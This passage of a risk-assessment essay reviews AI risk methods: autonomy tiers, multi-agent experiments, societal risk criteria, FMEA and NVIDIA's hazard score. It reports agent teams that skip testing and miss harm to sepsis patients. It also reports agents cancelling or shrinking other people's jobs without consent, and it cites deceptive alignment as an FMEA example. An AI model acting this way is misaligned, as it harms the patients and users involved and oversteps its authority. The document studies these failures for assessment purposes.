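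Rare evasion would change A only slightly. If 2% of the orders bypassed the clinicians and were no more dangerous than the rest, the expected number of people harmed would rise from 10 a year to just under 12, whereas bored clinicians could raise it to 50. Evasion matters much more where a single action can do enormous damage, because an average over many ordinary actions is then a poor measure of the risk. An assessor could record two autonomy ratings, one for what the deployer intends and one for what the system could do with its tools if it ignored its instructions.

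### Rating a team by its members

Organisations increasingly have several agents work on one task. Liu and colleagues give such a system the highest tier of any of its agents, because the effects of a high-risk agent can spread to the others. This rule avoids averaging, which could hide one dangerous agent, but it assumes that the whole system is no riskier than its riskiest agent.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. In one task, agents built software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of the cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both goals, so it had to sacrifice some safety or some savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had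 sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The drop was about 35 points for two other models, 5 for a fourth and 1 for the last. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, and the others dropped between 12 and 17.

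The single agent and the team have the same autonomy level because nobody approved the work in either version. Liu and colleagues also rate control over other agents, which could put the manager in a higher tier. But a tier for the whole team would not distinguish a 59-point loss from a 1-point loss, and the results on one task don't predict those on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams less often tested the finished software, less often discovered that it would harm patients, and less often tried to fix it when they did. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The explanation is weaker for the news task,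 where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. It also relies on another model's labels of the behaviours in the transcripts, and that model knew how each run had turned out.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, whether each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system did not reliably help either. An assessor who gives a team credit for having a reviewer may therefore be giving credit for a check that catches almost nothing. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code.

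The agents in that experiment at least had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different person. In one of their four settings, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and an agent has to move a routine appointment to make room. It succeeds if the urgent patient gets an appointment before the deadline and the displaced patient gets a new one. These are the success rates for one agent that serves everybody and for teams with one agent per caller:

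| Model | All facts in one call: one agent | Team | Facts spread over several calls: one agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Kandikatla and Radeljić use patient scheduling as their example of a low-consequence application because, they argue, mistakes cause inconvenience and do not directly affect safety. But a scheduling mistake can endanger a patient who is calling about urgent symptoms.

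Many of these failures came from doing too little, which autonomy levels don't capture because they rank agents by what they may do without asking. When Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts were spread over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts in 80% of cases, but no agent made the booking in time. In another setting, where researchers' agents shared a computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

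The remedies also depended on the setting. A lead agent helped with the computing budget. In group orders and bookings, letting only a lead agent check out worked about as well as rerunning the failed cases, with Opus 5 honouring the request in 47% and 46% of cases respectively. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. At the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the agents were told to book urgent patients on the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. A single agent without these instructions succeeded in 84.3% of cases. An assessor could not have predicted any of this by counting the agents or rating them one at a time, and so has to test the whole team with the instructions it will use, and test it again when those instructions change.

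## Representing who can be harmed

In the clinic experiment, the patient who could lose an appointment was not the one on the phone. A form that asks only about a system's users would leave that patient out. A form that asks for the "affected population" as one figure has a different problem, because the phrase covers several quantities that can move in opposite directions. The four invented risks each seriously harm ten people a year on average, but they differ in most other respects:

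| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 50,000 | 5,000 | 20 million | 1 million or more |
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100,000 at most |
| Victims of the worst single event, if errors are independent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 million |
| Vulnerability | Already ill | Already ill | From healthy adults to people in crisis | Like the general population |
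| Ability to refuse | Slight | Slight | Users can leave | None |
| Reversibility | Some patients recover | Some patients recover | Varies | Very little |
| Do the people at risk benefit? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not at all |

The number of people exposed is easy to find but can mislead. C exposes 4,000 times as many people as B but harms the same number. If the assistant gains 20 million users who run no risk, exposure doubles and the harm stays the same. The number exposed is therefore useful only when reported with the individual risk. Vulnerability is hard to use as a rating because the experts in the Delphi survey gave users a 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. However, a concrete description such as "already ill" still distinguishes B from C.

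Whether people can refuse a risk is often connected to whether they benefit from it. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980) points out that with projects such as power plants, a small group often bears the risk while a different group benefits. D is like this, because its victims may never have used the assistant. A user in C who dislikes the risk can leave, but then loses the assistant. A patient in B may not know that software placed the order, so a right to refuse is little use unless the hospital tells them.

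### Limits for a person and limits for an accident

Engineers and regulators often set separate limits on individual and collective risk, which Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call individual and societal risk criteria. An individual criterion caps any one person's chance of dying. If a hospital regulator applied such a cap to serious harm, at 1 in 1,000 a year, B would fail and the other three would pass.

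A societal criterion caps how often accidents of a given size may happen. The usual tool is a frequency–number plot, a version of Kaplan and Garrick's curve that counts accidents separately. The horizontal axis shows the number of victims, $N$, and the vertical axis shows how many accidents a year harm at least $N$ people. Both axes are logarithmic. The regulator draws a straight line across the plot and tolerates a risk if its curve doesn't rise above the line.

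In A, B and C, about ten accidents a year harm one person each, so the curve is at 10 for one victim and at zero for two or more. D's curve is flat at 1 in 100,000 up to a million victims. A line that allows $10/N$ accidents a year touches all four curves, because equal expected harm is equally tolerable under it. A catastrophe-averse regulator draws a steeper line. With a limit of $10/N^{1.2}$, A, B and C still pass, but an accident with a million victims may happen only once in 1.6 million years, and D is about 16 times too frequent.

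Rheinberger and Treich cite a proof by Evans and Verlander that following the line amounts to judging each option only by the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. Suppose a system has accidents of every size up to a million victims and its curve stays 1% below the $10/N$ line throughout. It would pass, although it would harm about 142 people a year. D would fail if it became 10% more likely, although it would then harm only 11 people a year. Rheinberger and Treich also object more generally that such limits have little theoretical basis.

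### How much worse one large accident is

An aversion exponent puts the same attitude into a score instead of a limit. The assessor counts an accident that harms $N$ people as $N^\alpha$, multiplies by how often it happens, and adds up the results. With $\alpha = 1.2$, each single-victim accident in A, B and C still counts as 1, so each risk scores 10. D scores 158:

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000^{1.2} \approx 158$$

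The result depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent | A, B and C | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 158 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 million |

The 0.84 comes from one of Rheinberger's experiments, in which people chose between policies that reduced either the number of fatal road accidents or the number of deaths per accident. They put more weight on the number of accidents, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

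Most surveys had results similar to that experiment's. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about other people's lives. Thirteen found that people accept the more catastrophic option, three found that people avoid it, and three were mixed. In one study, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. Two thirds considered the separate accidents worse, and a fifth considered the single accident worse.

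These surveys are weak evidence about D. The choices were hypothetical and mostly involved fewer than 1,000 people. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 78% chose the gamble over the certain outcome when the options described deaths, but 72% chose the certain outcome when the same options described lives saved. Some results have also failed to replicate. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, found that most people would accept one certain death to spare 100 people an independent 1 in 100 risk each. In a later attempt to replicate this, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

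The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for aversion whatever the surveys find. He thinks that losing 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. This is plausible, since few doctors, farmers or rescuers would be left to help the survivors. But a regulator using an exponent of 1.2 would eliminate D rather than prevent 150 separate injuries a year, and 140 more people would suffer serious harm in an average year as a result. If the exponent is meant to reflect the damage that follows a disaster, an assessor can instead estimate that damage and add it to the number of victims. Other people can check such an estimate more easily than an exponent.

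The exponent's effect also depends on what counts as one accident. Suppose all the harm in C comes from one faulty update every ten years, which injures 100 users at once. The expected harm is still ten injuries a year and each user's risk is unchanged, but with $\alpha = 1.2$ the score rises from 10 to 25.

### When equal risks make disasters likelier

A cap on individual risk encourages planners to spread risk evenly, and an aversion exponent encourages them to avoid large losses. Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these aims can conflict. Suppose two people run independent risks of dying, $p_1$ and $p_2$, where $p_1$ is larger. A planner moves risk $\delta$ from the first person to the second, up to the point where their risks are equal.

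1. The expected number of deaths stays at $p_1 + p_2$, because one risk falls by as much as the other rises.
2. The chance that both people die changes from $p_1 p_2$ to $(p_1 - \delta)(p_2 + \delta)$, which equals $p_1 p_2 + \delta(p_1 - p_2 - \delta)$. The added term is positive because $\delta$ is at most half the gap between the two risks.
3. Since the average hasn't changed, the chance that nobody dies must rise by the same amount, and the chance of exactly one death falls by twice as much.

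Dividing a risk more equally is fairer, but it also makes multiple deaths more likely. If one person is certain to die and another is safe, exactly one dies. If each independently faces a 50% risk instead, there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that both live. Anyone who prefers the second arrangement because it is fairer, and who values outcomes only by the number of deaths, must be willing to accept a chance of two deaths in exchange for an equal chance of none.

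Such a gamble isn't always unreasonable. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person has a 25% chance of dying however the family splits up, but if they fly together, they are unlikely to have to mourn one another. The US president and vice president, by contrast, fly separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

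The conflict that Keeney found is very small when risks are small and independent. Spreading the ten expected victims across the 20 million users in C instead of the 5,000 patients in B makes individual risks far more equal, but raises the variance of the yearly number of victims only from 9.98 to 10. D's variance is about 10 million because its victims are all harmed in the same event.

Keeney assumed that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) consider dependent risks in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. In one example, two people face independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so the probability that both die is 1/8. A planner then equalises the risks at 3/8 each. If the two people now always live or die together, the probability that both die rises to 3/8. If they never die together, it falls to zero, and the new arrangement is both fairer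 and less catastrophic. For two people, fairness is certain to conflict with avoiding catastrophe only if equalising the risks doesn't make their fates less correlated. Software developers can influence this correlation, for instance by not updating every copy at once.

### A table for falling drones

Drone regulators have a working method for rating risk by who is underneath. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) is version 2.5 of guidance from an international group of aviation authorities, and EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) brought that version into the European Union's drone rules. An operator starts by looking up a ground risk class, based on the size and speed of the aircraft and the number of people per square kilometre below it. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* gives the current table:

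| People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | 3 m, 35 m/s | 8 m, 75 m/s | 20 m, 120 m/s | 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Below 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Below 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Below 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Below 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Below 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Above 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

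Below the first row, this is a logarithmic grid like the repaired risk matrix. EASA's *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* (2023) give the ground area that a crashing aircraft can hit as 8 square metres for the smallest size and 80,000 for the largest, with each column ten times the one before. A one-metre drone over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre would hit 0.04 people on average, as would a three-metre drone over 500 people per square kilometre. Both are in class 5, and one class higher means ten times as many people hit.

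The operator can lower the class with safety measures, and then combines the final class with a rating for the risk of hitting other aircraft. The result is one of six assurance levels, which determine what the operator must prove about the aircraft, crew and procedures. The method explicitly excludes large drones over dense crowds.

SORA can use so few inputs because a falling drone harms only people near where it falls. Population maps show roughly how many people are nearby, and the size and speed of the aircraft limit the damage. EASA says its standard areas may be too conservative for some uses, and its guidelines offer models and a tool for calculating the area.

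Software has no comparable area. The highest class in the table corresponds to about 4,000 people beneath the aircraft (50,000 per square kilometre over 0.08 square kilometres), while a faulty update to the assistant can reach 20 million users on the same day. The distance between users doesn't determine whether they face similar risks. In D, the attacker chooses the victims, so a map of the assistant's users wouldn't show who is in danger.

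The idea of limiting the area can still help with software faults. A and B can directly harm only the hospital's own patients, much as a drone over a controlled area can harm only the people inside it. For C, the developer could release each update to a tenth of the users and wait before releasing it to everyone. If the developer always caught the faulty update that injures 100 users every ten years while it was limited to that first group, it would injure ten instead, and the expected harm would fall from ten people a year to one. A staged release would not help with D, because the assistant may be working exactly as its developer intended.

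### Scoring recorded incidents

An assessor who has no map of who is exposed can look at who has already been harmed. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses 816 expert annotations of incidents in a public repository, each recording a type of harm and the group it affected. It ranks nine groups by how severe harm to each would be, in an illustrative order from least to most severe: artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. Assessors can change the order, and they don't have to decide how much more severe harm to one group is than harm to the next.

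For each type of harm, Vei and colleagues draw a curve from the share of annotations in each group and take the area under it as the score. With nine groups, this simplifies to

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{average rank} - 0.5}{9}$$

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85. Physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

The method does assume distances between the groups, because averaging their ranks treats every step as equal. A type of harm that falls half on workers (rank 5) and half on the general public (rank 9) gets the same score as one that falls entirely on vulnerable groups (rank 7). Harm that falls only on workers and harm spread evenly over all nine groups both score 0.5, so the score doesn't reliably measure how concentrated harm is, although Vei and colleagues describe it that way. The score also leaves out how many people each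 incident harmed and how badly, so a bruise and a death count the same if both are physical harm to the same group.

Vei and colleagues tested whether the results depend on how they ordered the groups. Swapping up to five random pairs of neighbouring groups hardly changed the ranking of harms. But these changes are small, since reversing the whole order takes 36 such swaps. A full reversal would subtract every score from one, so political and economic harm would drop from first place to last. Someone who believes that harm to vulnerable people is worse than harm to the government or the public at large could reasonably object to the original order. More data can't settle the choice of order because it depends on values.

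They also deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random, and the types of harm with the highest and lowest scores stayed the same. But incidents don't go unreported at random. Suppose that a type of harm affects workers in 80 incidents and the general public in 20, for a score of 0.59. If the repository contains a tenth of the worker incidents and nine tenths of the public ones, it has 8 and 18 records, and the score is 0.81. Deleting records at random would leave that error in place, because the missing incidents were never in the repository.

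All four invented risks could be missing from such a repository. The effects of a wrong dose can look like a complication of the patient's illness, so A and B might produce few reports. Users harmed by the assistant's advice in C may not realize that the advice was the cause. D would be widely reported, but it almost certainly hasn't happened yet. Incident records are good evidence that a kind of harm is possible, but not of how often it occurs or who suffers most.

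*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) compares a new AI product with 2,034 past incidents and shows the assessor the most relevant ones. It originally matched products and incidents on eight features, including the target user group but not other people the product might affect. When 21 people with AI experience tried it, participants wanted it to record affected people beyond the end users, to distinguish children, elderly people and marginalised communities from the general public, and to consider effects on whole communities. One participant complained about a focus on reputational damage when the harm could be to users or society.

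Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including one for vulnerable groups. In the retrained system, a match on vulnerable groups had less than half the weight of a match on target users. This weight measures how well the feature predicts which incidents another AI model labels as relevant, not how much vulnerable people matter. The participants were mostly graduate students and researchers, and Tang and colleagues did not select them for having been harmed by AI. Their requests show what assessors notice is missing, but people who have been harmed might ask for something else.

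### One number or several

A manager with a limited budget still has to choose whom to protect. Suppose the developer and the hospital can afford only one of two improvements. Halving the risk in B would spare five patients a year, while cutting the risk in C by 60% would spare six users. A manager who counts victims would choose C, although each patient in B would face 2,000 times the risk of a user in C even after the improvement to B.

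People who want to combine the harms into one number argue that every such choice trades one group against another anyway, and that a formula at least makes the trade visible. The formula can also account for fairness. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish the number of deaths from the fairness of who dies and of the process that led to the deaths. *Technical Note—Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (1985) combines measures of fairness with the number of possible deaths to rank the options.

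A formula can include fairness and still give it almost no influence. One rule that Rheinberger and Treich discuss gives extra weight to people with worse prospects by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to each person's prospects and adding up the results. If "prospects" means the chance of escaping serious harm, a patient in B has 99.8% and a user in C has 99.99995%. With a square root, the same small reduction in risk counts only about 0.1% more for the patient, so the rule still favours C. The rule also ignores whether victims suffer harm together or separately. Other rules can give extra weight to catastrophes, but those that Rheinberger and Treich describe ignore how unequal the individual risks were beforehand.

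Opponents of a single number object that it lets small gains for many people outweigh a serious risk to a few, including people who never agreed to the risk and get nothing in return. They can also point out that experts disagree about the formula. *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989) compares whole distributions of deaths instead of adding up separate attributes, and it has to identify which principles for comparing them are compatible. Keeping the harms separate avoids choosing a formula, but someone still has to choose between B and C, and may do so without explaining why.

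As a compromise, some regulators first reject every option that breaks a limit, then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. With an individual cap of 1 in 1,000, the hospital would have to improve B first, because halving B's risk brings it exactly to the cap. The people who set the cap would have to justify making the six users in C wait, and check what happens without the system. If clinicians working alone seriously harmed 1 in 250 of the same patients, switching B off to comply with the cap would double the risk for the people the cap was meant to protect.

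## Multiplying ratings: failure mode analysis and NVIDIA's hazard score

A hospital that would rather improve B than switch it off needs to know where an order can go wrong. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for finding out. A team lists the ways each part of a system can fail and scores each failure to decide which to fix first. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual steps, which for B might look like this:

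1. List what each part should do. The model writes an order, the automatic checks compare it with the maximum dose, and a pump delivers the drug.
2. List the failure modes, meaning the ways each part can fail to do its job. The model might write milligrams instead of micrograms.
3. Find the causes. Perhaps the patient's record gives the dose without a unit.
4. Trace the effects, first nearby and then on the whole system. If the hospital has no maximum dose on file for that drug, the checks pass the order and the patient gets a thousand times too much.
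5. Rate the failure's severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number (RPN).
6. Propose fixes, starting with the highest numbers.

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

A higher number is worse on every scale, so a detection rating of 10 means that people will almost certainly miss the failure. The detection scale is easy to get backwards. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) prints it the other way round, which would give the failures that are hardest to detect the lowest scores.

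### What the product hides

Suppose the hospital's list includes a lethal dose, which is rare and which the checks nearly always stop, with ratings of 10, 2 and 2, and a badly worded note to the pharmacist, with ratings of 2, 5 and 4. Both have an RPN of 40. Another 19 combinations of ratings also give 40, with severities ranging from 1 to 10.

Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different products, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) adds that 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways, and that no combination gives a number between 900 and 1,000. The ties are a more serious problem than the gaps, because they can give a fatal failure the same score as a nuisance. The gaps themselves do little harm, since 120 levels are more than most teams could use.

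Ciani and colleagues also object that the product is too sensitive to small changes in the ratings. One more point of severity adds 64 to the RPN when occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 when both are 1. Expected harm behaves the same way, since one more victim per accident adds more harm when accidents are frequent. The objection holds only because the ratings are ranks, and the product of ranks has no meaning, as with the risk matrix.

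*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) assigns occurrence ratings from 1, for frequencies below 0.01%, to 10, for those above 5%. Frequency increases 500-fold over these nine steps, so each step roughly doubles it on average. Yet raising the rating from 1 to 2 doubles the RPN, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11%.

The same scales make A and B look too similar. In both, the model writes a dangerous order for 1% of patients. The checks and the clinician together miss 2% of these orders in A, and the checks alone miss 20% in B. An assessor might rate severity 10 and occurrence 7 for both, with a detection rating of 5 for A and 9 for B. B's RPN is then 630, only 1.8 times A's 350, although a patient in B faces ten times the risk. Neither RPN would change if the hospital had ten times as many patients.

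Adding the ratings would be better if every scale were logarithmic, and the 2018 edition of the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, includes such a version. Ciani and colleagues count only 28 possible totals, with as many as 75 combinations giving the same total, and consider this the version's main weakness. On properly logarithmic scales those ties would be correct, as they are on the repaired risk matrix. Severity is a harder problem. As Krisper notes, the usual FMEA scale runs from annoyances through the loss of secondary and primary functions to failures of safety, and nobody has shown that each step multiplies severity by the same factor.

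### The car industry's priority table

Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure rated 10, 8 and 3 with one rated 3, 8 and 10. Both have an RPN of 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. Carmakers knew about such ties, and the older manual required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) called the RPN method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

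In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA QMC, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019; VDA QMC, 2023). A team looks up its three ratings in a table to get a priority of high, medium or low. The table gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, the team must act on a high priority and should act on a medium one. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for the same industry, later introduced the same method.

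The table sorts 1,000 combinations of ratings into three groups, so it has far more ties than the RPN. But its designers could decide which failures belong together, whereas RPNs tie whenever the ratings happen to multiply to the same number. The table is therefore better for deciding whether to act, but worse for deciding which of forty high-priority failures to fix first. It also has no column for the number of people exposed.

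Other fields still multiply ratings. In radiotherapy, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) calculates RPNs from ratings of 1 to 10, but acknowledges that these are ordinal judgements by experts, not measured risks.

### Does AI have parts that fail?

Khlaaf has a more basic objection, which would remain even with a better scoring rule. Engineers developed FMEA for hardware parts that fail at random, but software doesn't fail at random. An AI system can also cause harm when every part works as designed. Khlaaf therefore considers FMEA unsuitable for finding the harms of AI, and notes that even for hardware it should be part of a broader assessment of the whole system.

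For example, the hospital's clinicians miss a larger share of dangerous orders once the automatic checks have removed the easy ones. The checks and the clinicians both work as specified, so a complete list of broken parts could still omit the problem.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) avoid part of the objection by analysing the work surrounding a model instead of its internals. They studied image generators used by artists, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 developers and evaluators. Using FMEA, they identified 22 failure modes in preparing the training data, 14 in connecting the model to its filters and 11 in an artist's use of the product. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

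Twelve of the 22 data failures had clear social or ethical implications, and at least one, to the researchers' knowledge, had not been identified before. In that case, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. These words often come from marginalised groups, so the model would serve artists from those groups badly. This is a good result for a method designed for machinery, and the analysis required no knowledge of the model's architecture.

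The scores were less convincing than the list. These are the three sample failures for the filter that removes sensitive data:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data is not filtered at all | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Sensitive data is only partly filtered | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| The filter removes too much, so the dataset is too small | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

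A missing filter ranks below too little data. That order could be right if a missing filter is much rarer, but ratings of 4 and 7 don't show how much rarer. Under the car industry's old exception for severities of 9 and 10, the missing filter would have needed attention whatever its rank.

The researchers also applied system-theoretic process analysis, which involves mapping who controls what and working out how each instruction could go wrong. They found that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. Their FMEA of the same stage had not included this failure, because it arises in the communication between two teams rather than within a single step. The trial therefore supports Khlaaf's point about interactions, but it also shows that FMEA can find useful things. It was a proof of concept by the researchers themselves, and nobody has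 tested whether the failures they listed are the ones that occur.

Practitioners had similar reservations in the 2022 interviews, in which Rismani and colleagues spoke to 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. The participants liked the method's structure, but some doubted that anyone could divide a large model into functions and questioned how the method would work for a model with no defined application. These were first impressions after an introduction of about five minutes, and the participants had no expertise in safety engineering.

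Newer versions of FMEA broaden what counts as a "part". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that also covers tools, human habits, organisations, attackers and the collective behaviour of several agents. A hospital using it would at least have a row for clinicians who trust the model too much. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses FMEA to sort failures that monitoring software has found in AI agents. It multiplies severity, probability and exposure, and sends the most severe categories to a person. Leaving out a detection rating makes sense because the failures have already been detected.

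Touzet and colleagues give an example in which the "part" is the training that aligns a model with its developers' wishes, and the failure is deceptive alignment, where the model only appears to share their goals. They describe the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. The entry is a useful reminder to look for deception, but a score calculated from it would mean little. With severity and detection both at 10, each point of occurrence would add 100 to the score, and nobody has a failure rate on which to base the occurrence rating.

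### NVIDIA's first stage: the highest of three ratings

The chipmaker and AI developer NVIDIA uses a hazard score that runs from 1 to 64. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes the company's framework, which has applied since August 2025. At that time NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, meaning general-purpose models more capable than any existing ones. It has since announced a coalition with other AI companies to build open models at the frontier (NVIDIA, 2026).

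The first stage rates a product from 1 to 5 on three attributes:

| Rating | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendation, translation | Only answers requests |
| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Deterministic agent |
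| 3 | Health care, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| 5 | None | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval |

The highest of the three ratings becomes the product's rating, so a harmless setting can't offset a dangerous degree of autonomy. Products rated 4 or 5 require a detailed assessment. The head of the business unit can approve a 4, but a 5 needs approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. For lower ratings, engineers mostly document their results.

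This stage can give A and B different scores. Suppose the hospital tests the model on medication orders and technically restricts it to that task, so that its capabilities no longer count as undefined. Both systems get a 3 for their use in health care. A gets a 4 overall because it is arguably an autonomous agent with human oversight, and B gets a 5 because it acts without approval. Simkin and colleagues allow a lower score when a model's use is restricted, but not for ordinary safety measures. For example, a perception system for a self-driving car remains a 3 even if its perception is perfect.

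Without the restriction, all four invented risks get a 5 because they come from the same general-purpose model. For C and D, the 5 depends on the capabilities column alone. The public assistant gets a 1 for autonomy because it only answers requests, and a 1 for use because it has "no intended industry". This gives a product that anyone can use for anything the lowest rating for context. The maximum rule prevents that from lowering the overall rating as long as the assessor considers the model's capabilities undefined.

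Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple classification has known reliability problems, but argue that it is still a better proxy for risk than the computing power used to train a model, which some rules rely on. They are right in the hospital's case, because A and B run on the same model and so can't be distinguished by training compute.

### The hazard score

In the second stage, engineers describe the product's operating conditions, list its hazards and score each one:

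$$\text{Risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

The first bracket stands for severity and the second for what NVIDIA calls observability. The possible values are:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | High 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual 0.5 |
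| Detectability | Latent 2, hard to detect 1, easily detectable 0.5 |
| Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localized 0.5 |

Severity here depends only on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. The formula omits the number of people harmed and how badly they are hurt. The sudden loss of a fingertip and a million sudden deaths both get the maximum of 4, because both are permanent and instantaneous.

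Easier detection always lowers the score, even if nobody can act on it. Suppose B's pump delivers a fatal dose within seconds and then sounds an alarm. If the fault was latent before the hospital installed the alarm and occurs at random, the second bracket falls from 4 to 2.5, which cuts the score by more than a third. The patient is no safer, although the alarm may help the hospital protect the next one. Krisper asks of FMEA whether a hazard is less severe just because someone can detect it. That question has a fair answer for FMEA, because Ciani and colleagues define detection as finding the failure before its effects appear. NVIDIA's table doesn't require detection to come before the effects. Its template even gives credit for a hidden watermark in disinformation, which helps only if someone checks for it and people then disregard the message.

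That template assigns the disinformation hazard a score of 49, which the formula cannot produce. Frequency and both brackets each have a maximum of 4 and a next-highest value of 3, so the highest possible score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the second highest is 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. The 324 combinations of values give only 36 different scores.

The template then lists three controls: blocking toxic prompts to reduce the likelihood, limiting the rate of requests to slow the onset, and the watermark. Together they bring the score down to 5. Starting from 48, the closest possible score, they could do this only if blocking prompts moved the frequency from "high" to "very low". The template is not a real assessment, so no decision depended on these numbers, but nobody seems to have calculated them with the framework's own formula.

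### Scoring B and D

To score the invented risks, an assessor first has to decide what "high" and "very low" mean, since the table attaches no probabilities to them. If frequency means the chance that the harm occurs this year, B is high and D is very low. The last row adds a minor fault for comparison:

| Hazard | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
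| B: harmful medication orders | 4 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 48 |
| D: misuse that causes a mass disaster | 1 | 2 + 2 | 0.5 + 2 | 10 |
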